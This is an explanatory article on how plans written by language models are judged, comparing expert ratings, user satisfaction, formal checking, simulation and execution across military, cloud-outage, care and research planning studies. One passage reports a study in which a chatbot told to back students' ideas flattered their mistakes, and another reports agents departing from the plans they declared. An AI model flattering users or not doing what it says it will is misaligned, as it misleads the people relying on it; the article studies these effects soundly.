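# Expert ratings and user satisfaction as measures of whether plans written by language models are correct

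## What plans, expert ratings and user satisfaction are

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and continues whatever text a person gives it. People now ask these models for plans as well as answers. A plan is a set of steps proposed to reach a goal under stated constraints, and a recommended action is a plan of one step. Evaluators often judge plans by collecting opinions from experts or users, but a plan that people rate highly can still fail. An expert rating is a score or verdict from someone qualified in the plan's field, usually given before anyone carries out the plan. User satisfaction is the user's own report of how good or helpful they found the plan or the conversation that produced it.

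### What the models plan

Military staffs draft courses of action, which are alternative ways of carrying out a mission. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used a language model to write them for a river-crossing battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Before drafting courses of action, staffs do mission analysis, in which they read everything available and state the problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models packets of ten to twelve documents about invented crises and asked for a mission analysis brief. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the ten crises, and the best model met 62% of them, as judged by another language model.

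Outage repair is a more everyday case. An on-call engineer has to find out why an online service went down and choose mitigation steps, such as undoing a recent change or correcting a setting. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tried GPT-3 models on this task at Microsoft. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) covers the same task with newer models, including GPT-5.2, and incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, GitHub and Atlassian. Companies already sell such tools, and the deployed systems listed in *SRE-Marathon* (2026) include some from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft.

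In *Can AI write my care plans?*, Oras, Puis and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write care plans for 11 patients from the records that the patients' care managers use. In *DisasterResponseGPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2023) asked three models how to reopen the road to a Californian city after a fictional earthquake and landslide. Research planning turns an idea into objectives, methods and a design for the experiments. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) tested models on this task, and in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do it better.

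### Why evaluators ask people

The obvious way to test a plan is to carry it out and see what happens. Goel and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation for a research plan, but they did not use it because experiments are slow and expensive, and many open-ended questions have no simulator. In medicine, learning by trial and error also raises ethical problems, because some of the plans will be flawed. Rescuers cannot repeat a landslide to compare two plans. Bad suggestions also do harm during an outage, and one Microsoft engineer worried that they would send colleagues in the wrong direction and lengthen the investigation.

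Comparing the model's plan with a human-written one takes less effort, but several different plans can all be right. Huang and colleagues point out, for example, that two sound research plans may use different datasets. Ahmed and colleagues compared three standard measures of overlap in wording with engineers' scores. The correlations ran from -0.42 to +0.62, so in some comparisons the suggestions worded most like the recorded answer tended to get lower scores from engineers. They note that their sample was small. Human plans can also be hard to get. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that a mission analysis brief takes a planning team a week or more, and they had no human briefs to compare against.

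The remaining way to assess a plan is by judgement. Goel and colleagues observe that researchers can often spot a plan's shortcomings before anyone runs an experiment, as an advisor does with a student's proposal. Ratings are useful only if the raters can do this often enough in the field in question.

### Four claims that one score can blur

Suppose an engineer gives a repair plan 4 out of 5. The engineer might mean that the plan reads well, that someone could carry it out, that carrying it out would reach the goal, or that the plan is better than the alternatives. Unless the evaluator asked about these separately, nobody can tell from the rating which one the engineer meant.

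Readability is the easiest quality to separate from the rest, and Ahmed and colleagues measured it separately from correctness. They asked 25 engineers who had handled the incidents to score each on a scale from 1 to 5, reminding them that "a readable text does not need to be correct." Every model scored higher on readability than on correctness. For mitigation steps, the two scores ranked two of the models in opposite order. CodeBERT, a small older model, averaged 3.04 for readability and 1.52 for correctness, while Curie, one of the GPT-3 models, averaged 2.52 and 2.28. Part of the gap in correctness arose because engineers picked the best of five suggestions from Curie but saw only one from CodeBERT. Still, anyone choosing between the two on readability would have chosen the model with the worse advice. Generic text is easy to read, and several engineers complained that CodeBERT's suggestions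 were generic.

Good prose may hide the facts that determine whether someone can carry out a plan. Most of the care managers in the study by Oras and colleagues found the structure of the plans "clear, concise, and easy to read". They also found therapies the patient had already stopped, missing active drugs, and an entry that belonged to the patient's spouse. In two cases, the reviewers saw a potential clinical risk if nobody corrected the medication errors. The disaster plans had a milder version of the problem. Two of the three models gave the same team several jobs, which works only if the team can do them one after another.

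Most people call a plan correct if it reaches the goal, but a score labeled "correctness" can measure something else. At Microsoft, the score recorded whether a suggestion was helpful and relevant compared with what the engineers had actually done. In one incident, the engineers had dealt with an upstream fault in another region, and the model proposed restarting the service. Ahmed and colleagues present this as a relevant suggestion, and it may have been, but nobody tried the restart, so it is unknown whether it would have restored the service.

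Some ratings compare a plan with an alternative. Machine-learning experts preferred the plans from Goel and colleagues' trained model to those from the untrained version for 70% of research goals. That is good evidence that training helped, but both plans could still fail in the laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich judged their disaster plans comparable to a human's, but they used only one human plan for one fictional landslide, and no one carried out any of the plans. Oras and colleagues assessed safety and added value separately. Reviewers called 9 of the 11 care plans safe or minimally risky, but only 4 of 11 reviewers thought the model had added anything meaningful to what they already knew.

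### Reliability and validity

If a clock is always ten minutes slow, two people who read it together will agree on the time, but both will be wrong.

Reliability is how far repeated ratings of the same plan give the same score, and inter-rater agreement is how far different people give the same plan the same score. Validity is how far a score measures what people take it to measure, which here is the correctness of the plan. Ratings can have high reliability and agreement but low validity. For example, experts who all favor confident writing can agree on every plan and approve the same bad ones. Repeating the ratings or adding experts who share that preference won't expose the problem. To find it, evaluators have to check the ratings against a criterion, which is independent evidence of correctness such as a simulation or a recorded result.

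A constant scoring error does less damage when the scores are used only for ranking. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had two more language models mark the briefs. Both were more lenient than the original marker by a roughly constant amount, which raised every score and left the ranking nearly unchanged. Such scores can still be used to rank models, but they don't help a commander decide whether a particular brief is good enough to use, because that depends on its absolute score.

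Unreliable ratings can't be very valid, because scores that vary at random don't measure whether a plan is correct. Evaluators therefore need consistent ratings first, and consistency is what they most often report, since measuring it takes only a second rater and an agreement statistic. In a study by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, four credentialed planners marked the same 190 items and agreed moderately with one another. The language model used as the grader agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed among themselves. The researchers write that experts would still have to rate whole briefs against the source documents to show that a higher score means a better mission analysis.

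Psychologists and educational researchers have debated validity for about a century, and their professional associations define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use (Shepard, 2016). By this definition, a rating can be valid for one use but not another. For example, an engineer's score might be good enough for choosing the better of two draft repairs but not for letting a program apply one unsupervised. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same measurement problems as social scientists and should borrow their tools.

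Researchers used to assign separate types of validity to separate types of test. Shepard describes how the field abandoned this practice, but the names are still useful labels for different kinds of evidence.

*Content validity* is how fully a measure covers what it should. A rating form for outage plans lacks content validity if it has no item on how to undo a failed repair.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a score measures the intended concept rather than some other quality. If polishing a care plan's prose raises its score without changing any step, the score partly measures style.

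*Predictive validity* is how well ratings given before a plan is carried out predict its result. If it is high, rescue plans that experts rated 5 will succeed more often than those they rated 2.

Content validity deserves more attention than it usually gets because these plans often fail by leaving something out. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures in their briefs by keyword. About 60% were outright omissions, under 2% were wrong or unsupported statements, and 28% were unsorted. An expert asked only whether anything in a brief is wrong could answer no in good faith and pass a brief with omissions.

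### An invented set of 100 plans

In an example with invented numbers, a language model writes 100 plans for restoring a failed online service. Engineers replay each plan in a simulator of that service, and 60 of the plans restore it.

Suppose 60 of 100 plans succeed. The base rate, the share of all plans that succeed whatever their rating, is then 60%. A rater who approves all 100 without opening them is right about 60 and makes 40 false acceptances, which are approvals of plans that fail. Two such raters agree on every plan, yet their approval carries no information about which plans succeed.

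In *SREGym* (2026), a real version of this set-up, researchers plant defects in a live test system and let a model try to repair them. They then check the state of the system itself instead of whether the alert has stopped. In ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a crude loop that kept restarting parts of the software cleared the alert in 8 of 18 problems without fixing the defect. A simulator that checked only the alert would have counted those 8 as working repairs. In the invented set, the engineers avoided this mistake, and the 60 successes are real.

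### The case for each measure

The best argument for expert ratings is that experts know constraints that no test encodes. A simulator includes only the constraints its builders thought of. The care plan with the spouse's entry in it came from the patient's own records, so an automated check against those records might well have passed it, while a care manager who knew the patient could see that it was wrong. In military planning, some 36% of the requirements in *MA-Bench* concern judgements that experts had to supply because they appear in no document. One is that a mission to protect civilians must stay visibly separate from any planning for regime change. Experts can also object to a plan before it does any harm, whereas a result is recorded only after the plan has been carried out.

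How much an expert knows about a case depends on how closely they were involved in it. Ahmed and colleagues consulted the engineers who had resolved each incident because, they report, even specialists find it hard to assess an incident they didn't work on. Some of the engineers had trouble remembering their own incidents after two months.

Users know what they wanted, and much of it never reaches the written request. In *COA-GPT* the model received the objective, the terrain and the position of every unit, and the feedback that followed was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The researchers had fixed that wording in advance to keep the comparison fair, but it is the kind of preference that a real commander would have and that would not appear on a map. Goel and colleagues likewise leave judgements of novelty and scientific value to the researcher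 who set the goal. In *DisasterResponseGPT* planning continued "until the user is satisfied with the final output". No one can judge better than the user whether a plan is the one they asked for, but the user had no more evidence than any other reader of the plan about whether the road would have opened.

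## Deciding whether a plan was correct

Evaluators can check ratings against six common criteria, from strongest to weakest: a formal check of every step, a check of the final state, simulation, execution in the world, comparison with a reference plan, and the verdict of an expert panel. The stronger criteria depend less on opinion, but they don't always match real conditions more closely. A formal check can prove that a plan works in a model of a hospital ward, but the plan may still fail if the real ward has two fewer nurses than the model.

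### Checking every step

Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, described a program that checks plans automatically, and most competitions between planning programs have used it. Someone first has to write the task in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The description lists the facts that are true at the start and those that must be true at the end. For each action, it also gives the preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take the action, and the effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. VAL then goes through the plan in order:

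1. It checks whether the first action's preconditions hold in the starting state. If one does not, the plan is not executable.
2. If they all hold, VAL updates the state by deleting the facts that the action makes false and adding those that it makes true.
3. It repeats the check and the update for each later action.
4. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. An executable plan that reaches the goal is valid.

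Suppose a green block sits on a red one, and the goal is to put the red block on a blue one. A plan that begins by picking up the red block fails immediately, because the robot arm can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. A plan that moves the green block to the table, picks up the red one and stops is executable but invalid, because the red block never reaches the blue one.

VAL can also check conditions that have to hold the whole time. Howey and colleagues worked on plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged from sunlight while other activities drained it. The battery can have enough charge at the start and end of a plan but run too low in between, so VAL calculates the charge over the whole period. When a plan fails, VAL reports what would have to change, for example that a machine must be switched on before it can start processing.

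In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues used VAL to check plans from GPT-4 and older models, so the results didn't depend on opinion. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 block-stacking problems. Of 50 people given one problem each, 39 solved it. Those models are long out of date, but the method still works. VAL can also help improve plans. When the researchers passed its error reports back to GPT-4, the model solved 41 of 50 problems it had previously failed, within 15 rounds.

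VAL checks a plan only against the written description of the task. If the description leaves out a closed bridge, VAL will accept a plan that crosses it. Howey and colleagues also point out that some goals, such as political, secret or changeable ones, can't be expressed in any planning language. Formal checking therefore suits tasks with known rules and a fixed set of actions, such as scheduling deliveries or operating a spacecraft, but not a care plan for someone with several illnesses, because nobody can list every effect of every treatment.

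### Checking the final state

A plan's result is often easier to inspect than its steps. *SREGym* checks the repaired system, and τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, checks the database that the agent has to update. This works only if a computer can read the final state and the evaluator knows what that state should be.

Open-ended tasks rarely meet the conditions for checking a plan by running it. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) considered this method for household tasks such as making breakfast. It required running the model's plan and a human's plan from the same starting state and comparing the results, but many of their tasks had no natural starting state.

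A state check also misses whatever the evaluator didn't think to inspect. If a repair plan restores a service by deleting a week of customer orders, it will pass a check that tests only whether the service responds.

### Simulation and execution

A simulator runs the plan in a model of the world, which can include chance, delays and opponents. Evaluators can run the same plan many times without hurting anyone. Simulators exist for many computer systems, robots and battles. But a plan can succeed in a simulator and fail in reality if the model leaves out something important, such as the chance that a road the plan relies on will flood.

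Carrying out the plan removes that problem. This is practical when failure does little harm, as with a kitchen robot, or when people were going to act anyway. Researchers have also carried out research ideas written by language models. However, the result also depends on the skill and luck of whoever carried out the plan, and nobody can observe what another plan would have done in the same case.

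### Reference plans and expert panels

If nobody can run the plan, an evaluator can compare it with a human-written one, if one exists, but a good plan may score low because two good plans may share few steps. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues took the length of the longest series of steps that two plans shared in the same order and divided it by the length of the longer plan. When they compared human-written plans for the same task with each other, the highest score was 0.489 out of 1.

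An expert panel can judge almost any plan, so evaluators use one when no other measure is available. The panel's judgment is a weak criterion for testing other experts, because a panel that overlooks the same problems they do will approve the same bad plans.

### How early studies judged plans

Early studies of plans by language models relied heavily on human judges, who weren't always experts. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues had GPT-3 and other models write steps for 88 household tasks. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete each task. The workers didn't know who or what had written a plan, and were told to use their first intuition. They approved 78% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model and 70% of the human-written plans. But on average 8% of those GPT-3 plans would run in VirtualHome, a household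 simulator, while all of the human plans would.

Many of the raters' approvals were reasonable. The simulator rejected steps like "microwave the chocolate milk", which any person would understand, and the people who wrote the human plans had to choose from a limited list of actions. But some approvals were mistakes. For the task "Go to sleep", a smaller model wrote the single step "Go to bed", and the researchers report that raters sometimes approved plans like this because they didn't notice the missing steps. Valmeekam and colleagues later wrote that people often give such plans "the benefit of doubt". GPT-3's original plans almost never ran in the simulator. When Huang, Abbeel and colleagues translated the steps into actions that the simulator accepted, the share that would run rose to 73%, but the raters' approval fell to 66%, so choosing by approval alone would have favored the original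 plans.

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) evaluated both plans and a robot's execution of them. Their system, SayCan, used a language model to choose among the skills of a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They gave it 101 instructions, such as bringing a drink or clearing up a spill. A plan counted as a success if two of three raters agreed that it could achieve the instruction. A run counted as a success if two of three raters who watched the robot agreed that it had achieved the instruction.

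| Setting | Plans judged successful | Runs judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot learned its skills | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |

The plans were almost as good in the real kitchen, but the robot carried them out less well. The gap between planning and execution was wider in a separate test with drawers, where raters approved the plans for all 21 requests but the robot completed only 33% of the requests. Ahn and colleagues attribute the failures to the robot's handling of the drawers, though someone who saw only the execution results might have blamed the planner.

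Some robotics researchers still decide by vote whether a plan was correct. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) bases all its success rates on the majority verdict of three evaluators.

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested COA-GPT's battle plans in simulation. They generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. The best version's average score was 3.4% lower than that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

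These plans were scored by a rule instead of by human raters, but someone still had to choose what earned points. The mission was to seize an objective in the corner of the map, yet the rule that Goecks and Waytowich describe gives no points for reaching it. Under that rule, one friendly loss also exactly cancels one enemy loss, which a commander might not accept. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. The researchers suggest that this happened because each unit followed a single order from the start, while the human could give new orders throughout the battle. The comparison therefore reflects both the quality of the plan and the freedom to change it. The enemy was also predictable, since its ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and its air unit flew a fixed patrol, so the scores don't show how the plans would do against an opponent who adapts.

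### Why one result is weak evidence

Suppose plan A succeeds 90% of the time and plan B succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluator runs each of them once, and the runs don't affect each other.

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 0.9 × 0.4 | 36% |
| Only B succeeds | 0.1 × 0.6 | 6% |
| Both succeed | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.4 | 4% |

If each plan is run once, the better plan, A, wins only 36% of the time. The two plans tie 58% of the time, and the worse plan, B, wins 6% of the time. With ten runs of each plan, A would have more successes about 92% of the time and B about 3%.

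Simulating a plan more times helps only if the outcome can vary between runs. Goecks and Waytowich report 50 simulations for each version of COA-GPT, but their game was mostly deterministic, and they attribute the spread in scores to differences between the plans. They therefore had closer to five independent results per version than 50.

Outside a simulator, evaluators usually get one result per plan, but they can still test the ratings by collecting results from many plans. For example, they can learn little from one failed rescue about whether an expert was wrong to approve the plan. With the results of 200 rescues, they can check whether the ratings predict which plans succeed.

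### Outcome bias

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, including everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but the outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

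Knowing the outcome can bias a panel that reviews plans after the fact. If its members know that a patient died, they may find faults in the care plan that they would have excused had the patient recovered. The panel's judgment would then partly reflect the outcome, so comparing the original ratings with each would not provide two independent checks. To avoid this, the evaluator can show the panel only the plan and the information available when it was written, and record the outcome separately.

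A sound decision can end badly. If an operation works for 90% of patients and the alternative works for 60%, a surgeon who knows nothing else about the patient should recommend the operation. That advice was still right for the patients in whom the operation fails. But if it fails in 40 of the surgeon's next 100 patients, the 90% figure was probably wrong for those patients, and the surgeon should stop relying on it.

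"Correct" can mean that the plan was the best choice given what the planner knew, or that it worked. Evaluators should decide which they mean before they see any results. Otherwise, when a plan fails, they can too easily blame bad luck or bad planning depending on whether the experts approved it.

### Plans that the executor did not follow

A result is weak evidence about whether a plan was correct if the person or program carrying it out didn't follow it. If an engineer skips half of a repair plan and the service recovers, the recovery doesn't show that the plan was correct.

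Software agents often depart from their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next. They were free to depart from the plan. A plan counted as followed if the model carried out all of its checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, the models followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs. (The abstract gives a range of 22% to 45%, but the detailed results include a model at 12% on software repair.) On the fourth, which involved using websites, the range was 42% to 68%.

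In simulated household tasks, the models followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the automatic check used to produce them agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who didn't agree much better with each other.

Oota and colleagues also had a language model score the household plans from 0 to 3, and the scores were barely related to success. The correlation was never stronger than 0.181, even when the software forced the agent to follow the plan, so departures from the plan can't be the whole explanation. The model may have been a poor judge. Most of its average scores were above 2.4, which suggests that it gave few plans low scores. The finding is a reason to be wary of that model's scores, but it doesn't show that a human expert's ratings would have been as weakly related to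 success.

Evaluators should record both what the executor did and what resulted. They should be careful about excluding plans that nobody followed. People often abandon a plan because it is going wrong, so the plans they follow to the end will look better than the full set.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with military staff.

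In the second experiment, DASH-2, the tools and the staff each chose weapons for a set of targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the machine plans weren't all viable. Their errors were subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor for the weather. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, sounds more favourable. It reports that the tools were about as accurate as the humans, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, though that second figure is a projection. Both accounts can be true if the staff made mistakes too,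 but neither gives the staff's error rate.

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in DASH-3, 97% of the courses of action from the best machine tool were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those from humans. She doesn't say who judged them or by what standard. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither article states whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine, or how many plans each percentage is based on.

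The participants worked in a simulated combat scenario, and staff added weather effects such as airfield closures by hand because the simulation couldn't fully handle them. But neither account says anyone ran the finished plans to see whether they would succeed, so the 97% may be a panel's opinion.

It is also unclear whether the number applies to language models. Henley mentions them as a possible source of hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs, and the Air Force's Colonel John Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations during the experiment. Neither account identifies the technology behind the best tool.

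Even if the judging was fair, the comparison favours the machines. Seven teams brought tools, six from industry and one from the Air Force. The 97% is the best tool's result, while the 48% is for human performance overall. The best human crew may have done much better than 48%, and the typical tool may have done much worse than 97%. A top result chosen after the fact also tends to be partly due to luck.

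Ohlund gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution. The organizers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The humans and the tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the developers of the winning tool had reworked the data so that their software could use it. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force could carry out.

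## Choosing raters and checking their skill

The accounts of DASH-3 don't give the judges' job titles, and readers couldn't tell from job titles alone how far to trust the verdicts. Evaluators also need to know whether judges have learned from their work which plans fail, how much they know about the case, and how often they notice a fault when there is one.

### What skill could add

Skilled people can test a plan in their heads. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of only one option. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and turned to another only if they couldn't easily fix the first. A rater can read a model's plan in the same way, and one who has done the work may notice that a step is missing, such as turning off the gas. A rater without that experience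 can only check the steps on the page.

Experts may also know things that they can't readily explain. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell which babies were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. If a model wrote a monitoring plan that listed the adult signs, the plan might look fine to most readers, but one of these nurses would probably reject it.

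Experience also teaches people what tends to go wrong. A plan to restart a database may look safe, but an engineer who has tried it may remember that all the waiting requests arrived at once and brought the database down again.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career studying the failures of intuitive judgment, and Klein its successes. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and they concluded that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that reliable signs precede success or failure, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

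Medicine and firefighting meet the first condition, a regular environment, fairly well, but the stock market and long-term politics don't. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing a win.

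Raters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early 20th-century doctor often had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. People who review plans face a milder version of this problem. If nobody carries out the plans they reject, they never find out which would have worked.

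The table applies the two conditions to several planning fields. Kahneman and Klein rate only medicine, firefighting and warfare. The other entries are rough inferences from how the work is done.

| Field | Are there reliable signs that a plan will fail? | How soon do planners learn the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Outage repair | Often, though the software keeps changing | Usually within hours |
| Care planning | For many treatments | Days for a side effect, years for a prevented stroke |
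| Military planning | Yes, with much uncertainty | Quickly in exercises, but few officers see many real battles |
| Disaster response | For common fires and floods, less so for rare events | Soon, but most planners see few disasters |
| Research planning | For flaws in the design, less so for the value of the idea | Months or years |

On-call engineers seem the best placed of these raters. Researchers soon hear from colleagues if an experiment lacks a control group, but they may wait years to learn whether the idea was any good.

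Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different fields. Those who studied decisions had looked mostly at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and when what they were judging didn't change as they judged it. Because a written plan stays the same while the patient or enemy it deals with may change, experts should find it easier to judge whether a plan contradicts itself than how an enemy will respond to it.

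Shanteau put nurses, physicians and auditors on both of his lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm in most professions. Evaluators should therefore choose raters to suit each question. A pharmacist might check the doses in a care plan while a care manager checks whether the patient could follow it at home.

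An expert may not have learned how to rate a language model's plans. When a human colleague's plan is clear and looks complete, that is often a sign that they took care over it. A language model can write an equally clear and complete-looking plan based on a misunderstanding of the case, so an expert who has spent years trusting such plans from colleagues may be misled.

Experts can't judge whether an intuition is sound by how sure they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

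When no available rater meets the two conditions, a simple rule may do as well as an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical ones, such as those made by a formula. The mechanical judgments were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts' in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. But building a good formula requires many similar cases with recorded results, which evaluators of a new kind of plan seldom have.

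### Novices, practitioners and specialists

Some evidence suggests that less knowledgeable raters miss more errors, but much of it comes from material other than plans. In the household study by Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, crowd workers sometimes approved plans with missing steps, but no specialists rated the same plans for comparison.

*Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model-written definitions of ontology terms. An ontology is a structured vocabulary that defines a field's terms, such as types of cell or disease, and records how they relate. GPT-4 and two other models wrote definitions for new terms. Ontology editors and curators scored these and the existing human definitions from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written each one. For biological accuracy,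 the human definitions averaged 4.33 and the best model's averaged 4.06.

The raters could also record how confident they were in their scores. When they were least confident, they scored the models' definitions about as highly as the human ones. The gap between the two sets of scores widened as confidence rose, and the correlation between gap and confidence was 0.97. The pattern is less firm than this correlation suggests, because the scale had only five levels of confidence and the correlation seems to be based on just those few points.

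Toro and colleagues conclude that novice editors are easier to fool, but they measured the raters' confidence, not their experience. Confident raters may also have recognized some of the human definitions, which were already in published ontologies. A definition is also much easier to judge than a plan, because a rater can check it against what is known without having to predict what will happen.

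The result is still useful for choosing raters. Someone who admits to knowing little about a topic is probably right, so evaluators can reasonably give that person's ratings less weight. High confidence is harder to interpret, because it could come from an expert or from someone unaware of how little they know.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied novices' use of chatbots, focusing on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to repair two faulty machine-learning models, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers had instructed one chatbot to support the students' ideas. The other had no such instruction and corrected mistakes more often.

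On average, the students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty model and a repaired one with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice that one was more sycophantic. Some blamed themselves, including one student who thought the work had gone badly because of the questions they had asked.

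The students partly noticed the difference. They rated the improvement in their model and the alternative ideas they received higher when they used the less sycophantic chatbot. An evaluator who asked only whether the chatbot was helpful would have missed this.

Bo and colleagues had no expert group, so their results don't show whether experts would have noticed the problem. Among the students, familiarity with the field didn't predict who noticed, although none of them was very experienced. The study does suggest a reason not to rely on novices to rate plans written for them. If a novice's request contains a mistake and the model builds the plan around it, the plan will be wrong but will look right to the novice, because it follows the novice's own mistake.

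A study could directly test whether senior staff judge plans more accurately by having junior and senior staff rate the same model-written plans, some with known faults, without telling them which ones were faulty. Both groups would need the same background documents and the same amount of time. Otherwise, a senior doctor who skims 20 plans between appointments could do worse than a trainee with a free afternoon, even if the doctor is more skilled.

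### Raters who know the case

Some errors are invisible to anyone who has only the plan to read. In *Can AI write my care plans?*, the care managers rated plans for patients they had chosen from their own practice. The errors they found differ in how much a rater would need to know to catch them:

- A careful reader could find some in the text alone, such as two treatments for the same high blood pressure or an unclear dose of the heart drug metoprolol.
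- Others require current records. Almost all the care managers said that the plan was out of date in some way.
- The entry that belonged to a patient's spouse may have required someone who knew the family.

A panel of excellent doctors who saw only the text could have agreed that a plan was safe while missing most of the second group and all of the third. We don't know how often this would happen, because the study had no comparison group of raters who didn't know the patients. It was also a small pilot, and the care managers may have picked patients they knew especially well.

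Some reviewers who already knew the patient still welcomed additions in the plan, including newly documented sleep apnea and information about an allergy. A nurse who had just taken over the same patient might have learned far more from the plan, so a score for added value depends heavily on who gives it.

Raters who know the case have weaknesses too. They may mark a plan down because it differs from what they did. If they know how the case turned out, outcome bias can affect their ratings. If much time has passed, they may have forgotten important details, as some of the Microsoft engineers had.

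If enough people are available, an evaluator can give the same plans to three groups: one that sees only the plan and the request, one that also sees the full records, and one that knows the case. The difference between the first two groups shows how much the records help, and any further gain in the third suggests that the records leave out something useful. With too few people for three groups, the evaluator should at least report which kind of rater gave the scores.

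### Testing raters with planted errors

Organizations often choose experts by reputation. Klein's field usually relies on the judgment of peers. For example, a firefighter counts as an expert if colleagues say a fire would have spread less with that person in charge. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare an expert's judgments with the best that anyone could make from the same information. Reputation is reasonable for finding candidates, but it doesn't show how often they miss a fault in a written plan. Evaluators can measure this by planting known errors in plans and counting how many each candidate misses.

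Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, used planted errors to test people checking the work of an AI judge. The judge, built on a language model, scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts, all with a degree and some teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and recorded how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

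An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the AI score at 1 or 2 out of 5. On average, the experts caught 44% of the 26 valid planted errors. They also raised false alarms by giving ratings that low to 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of two-point changes to 55% of four-point changes.

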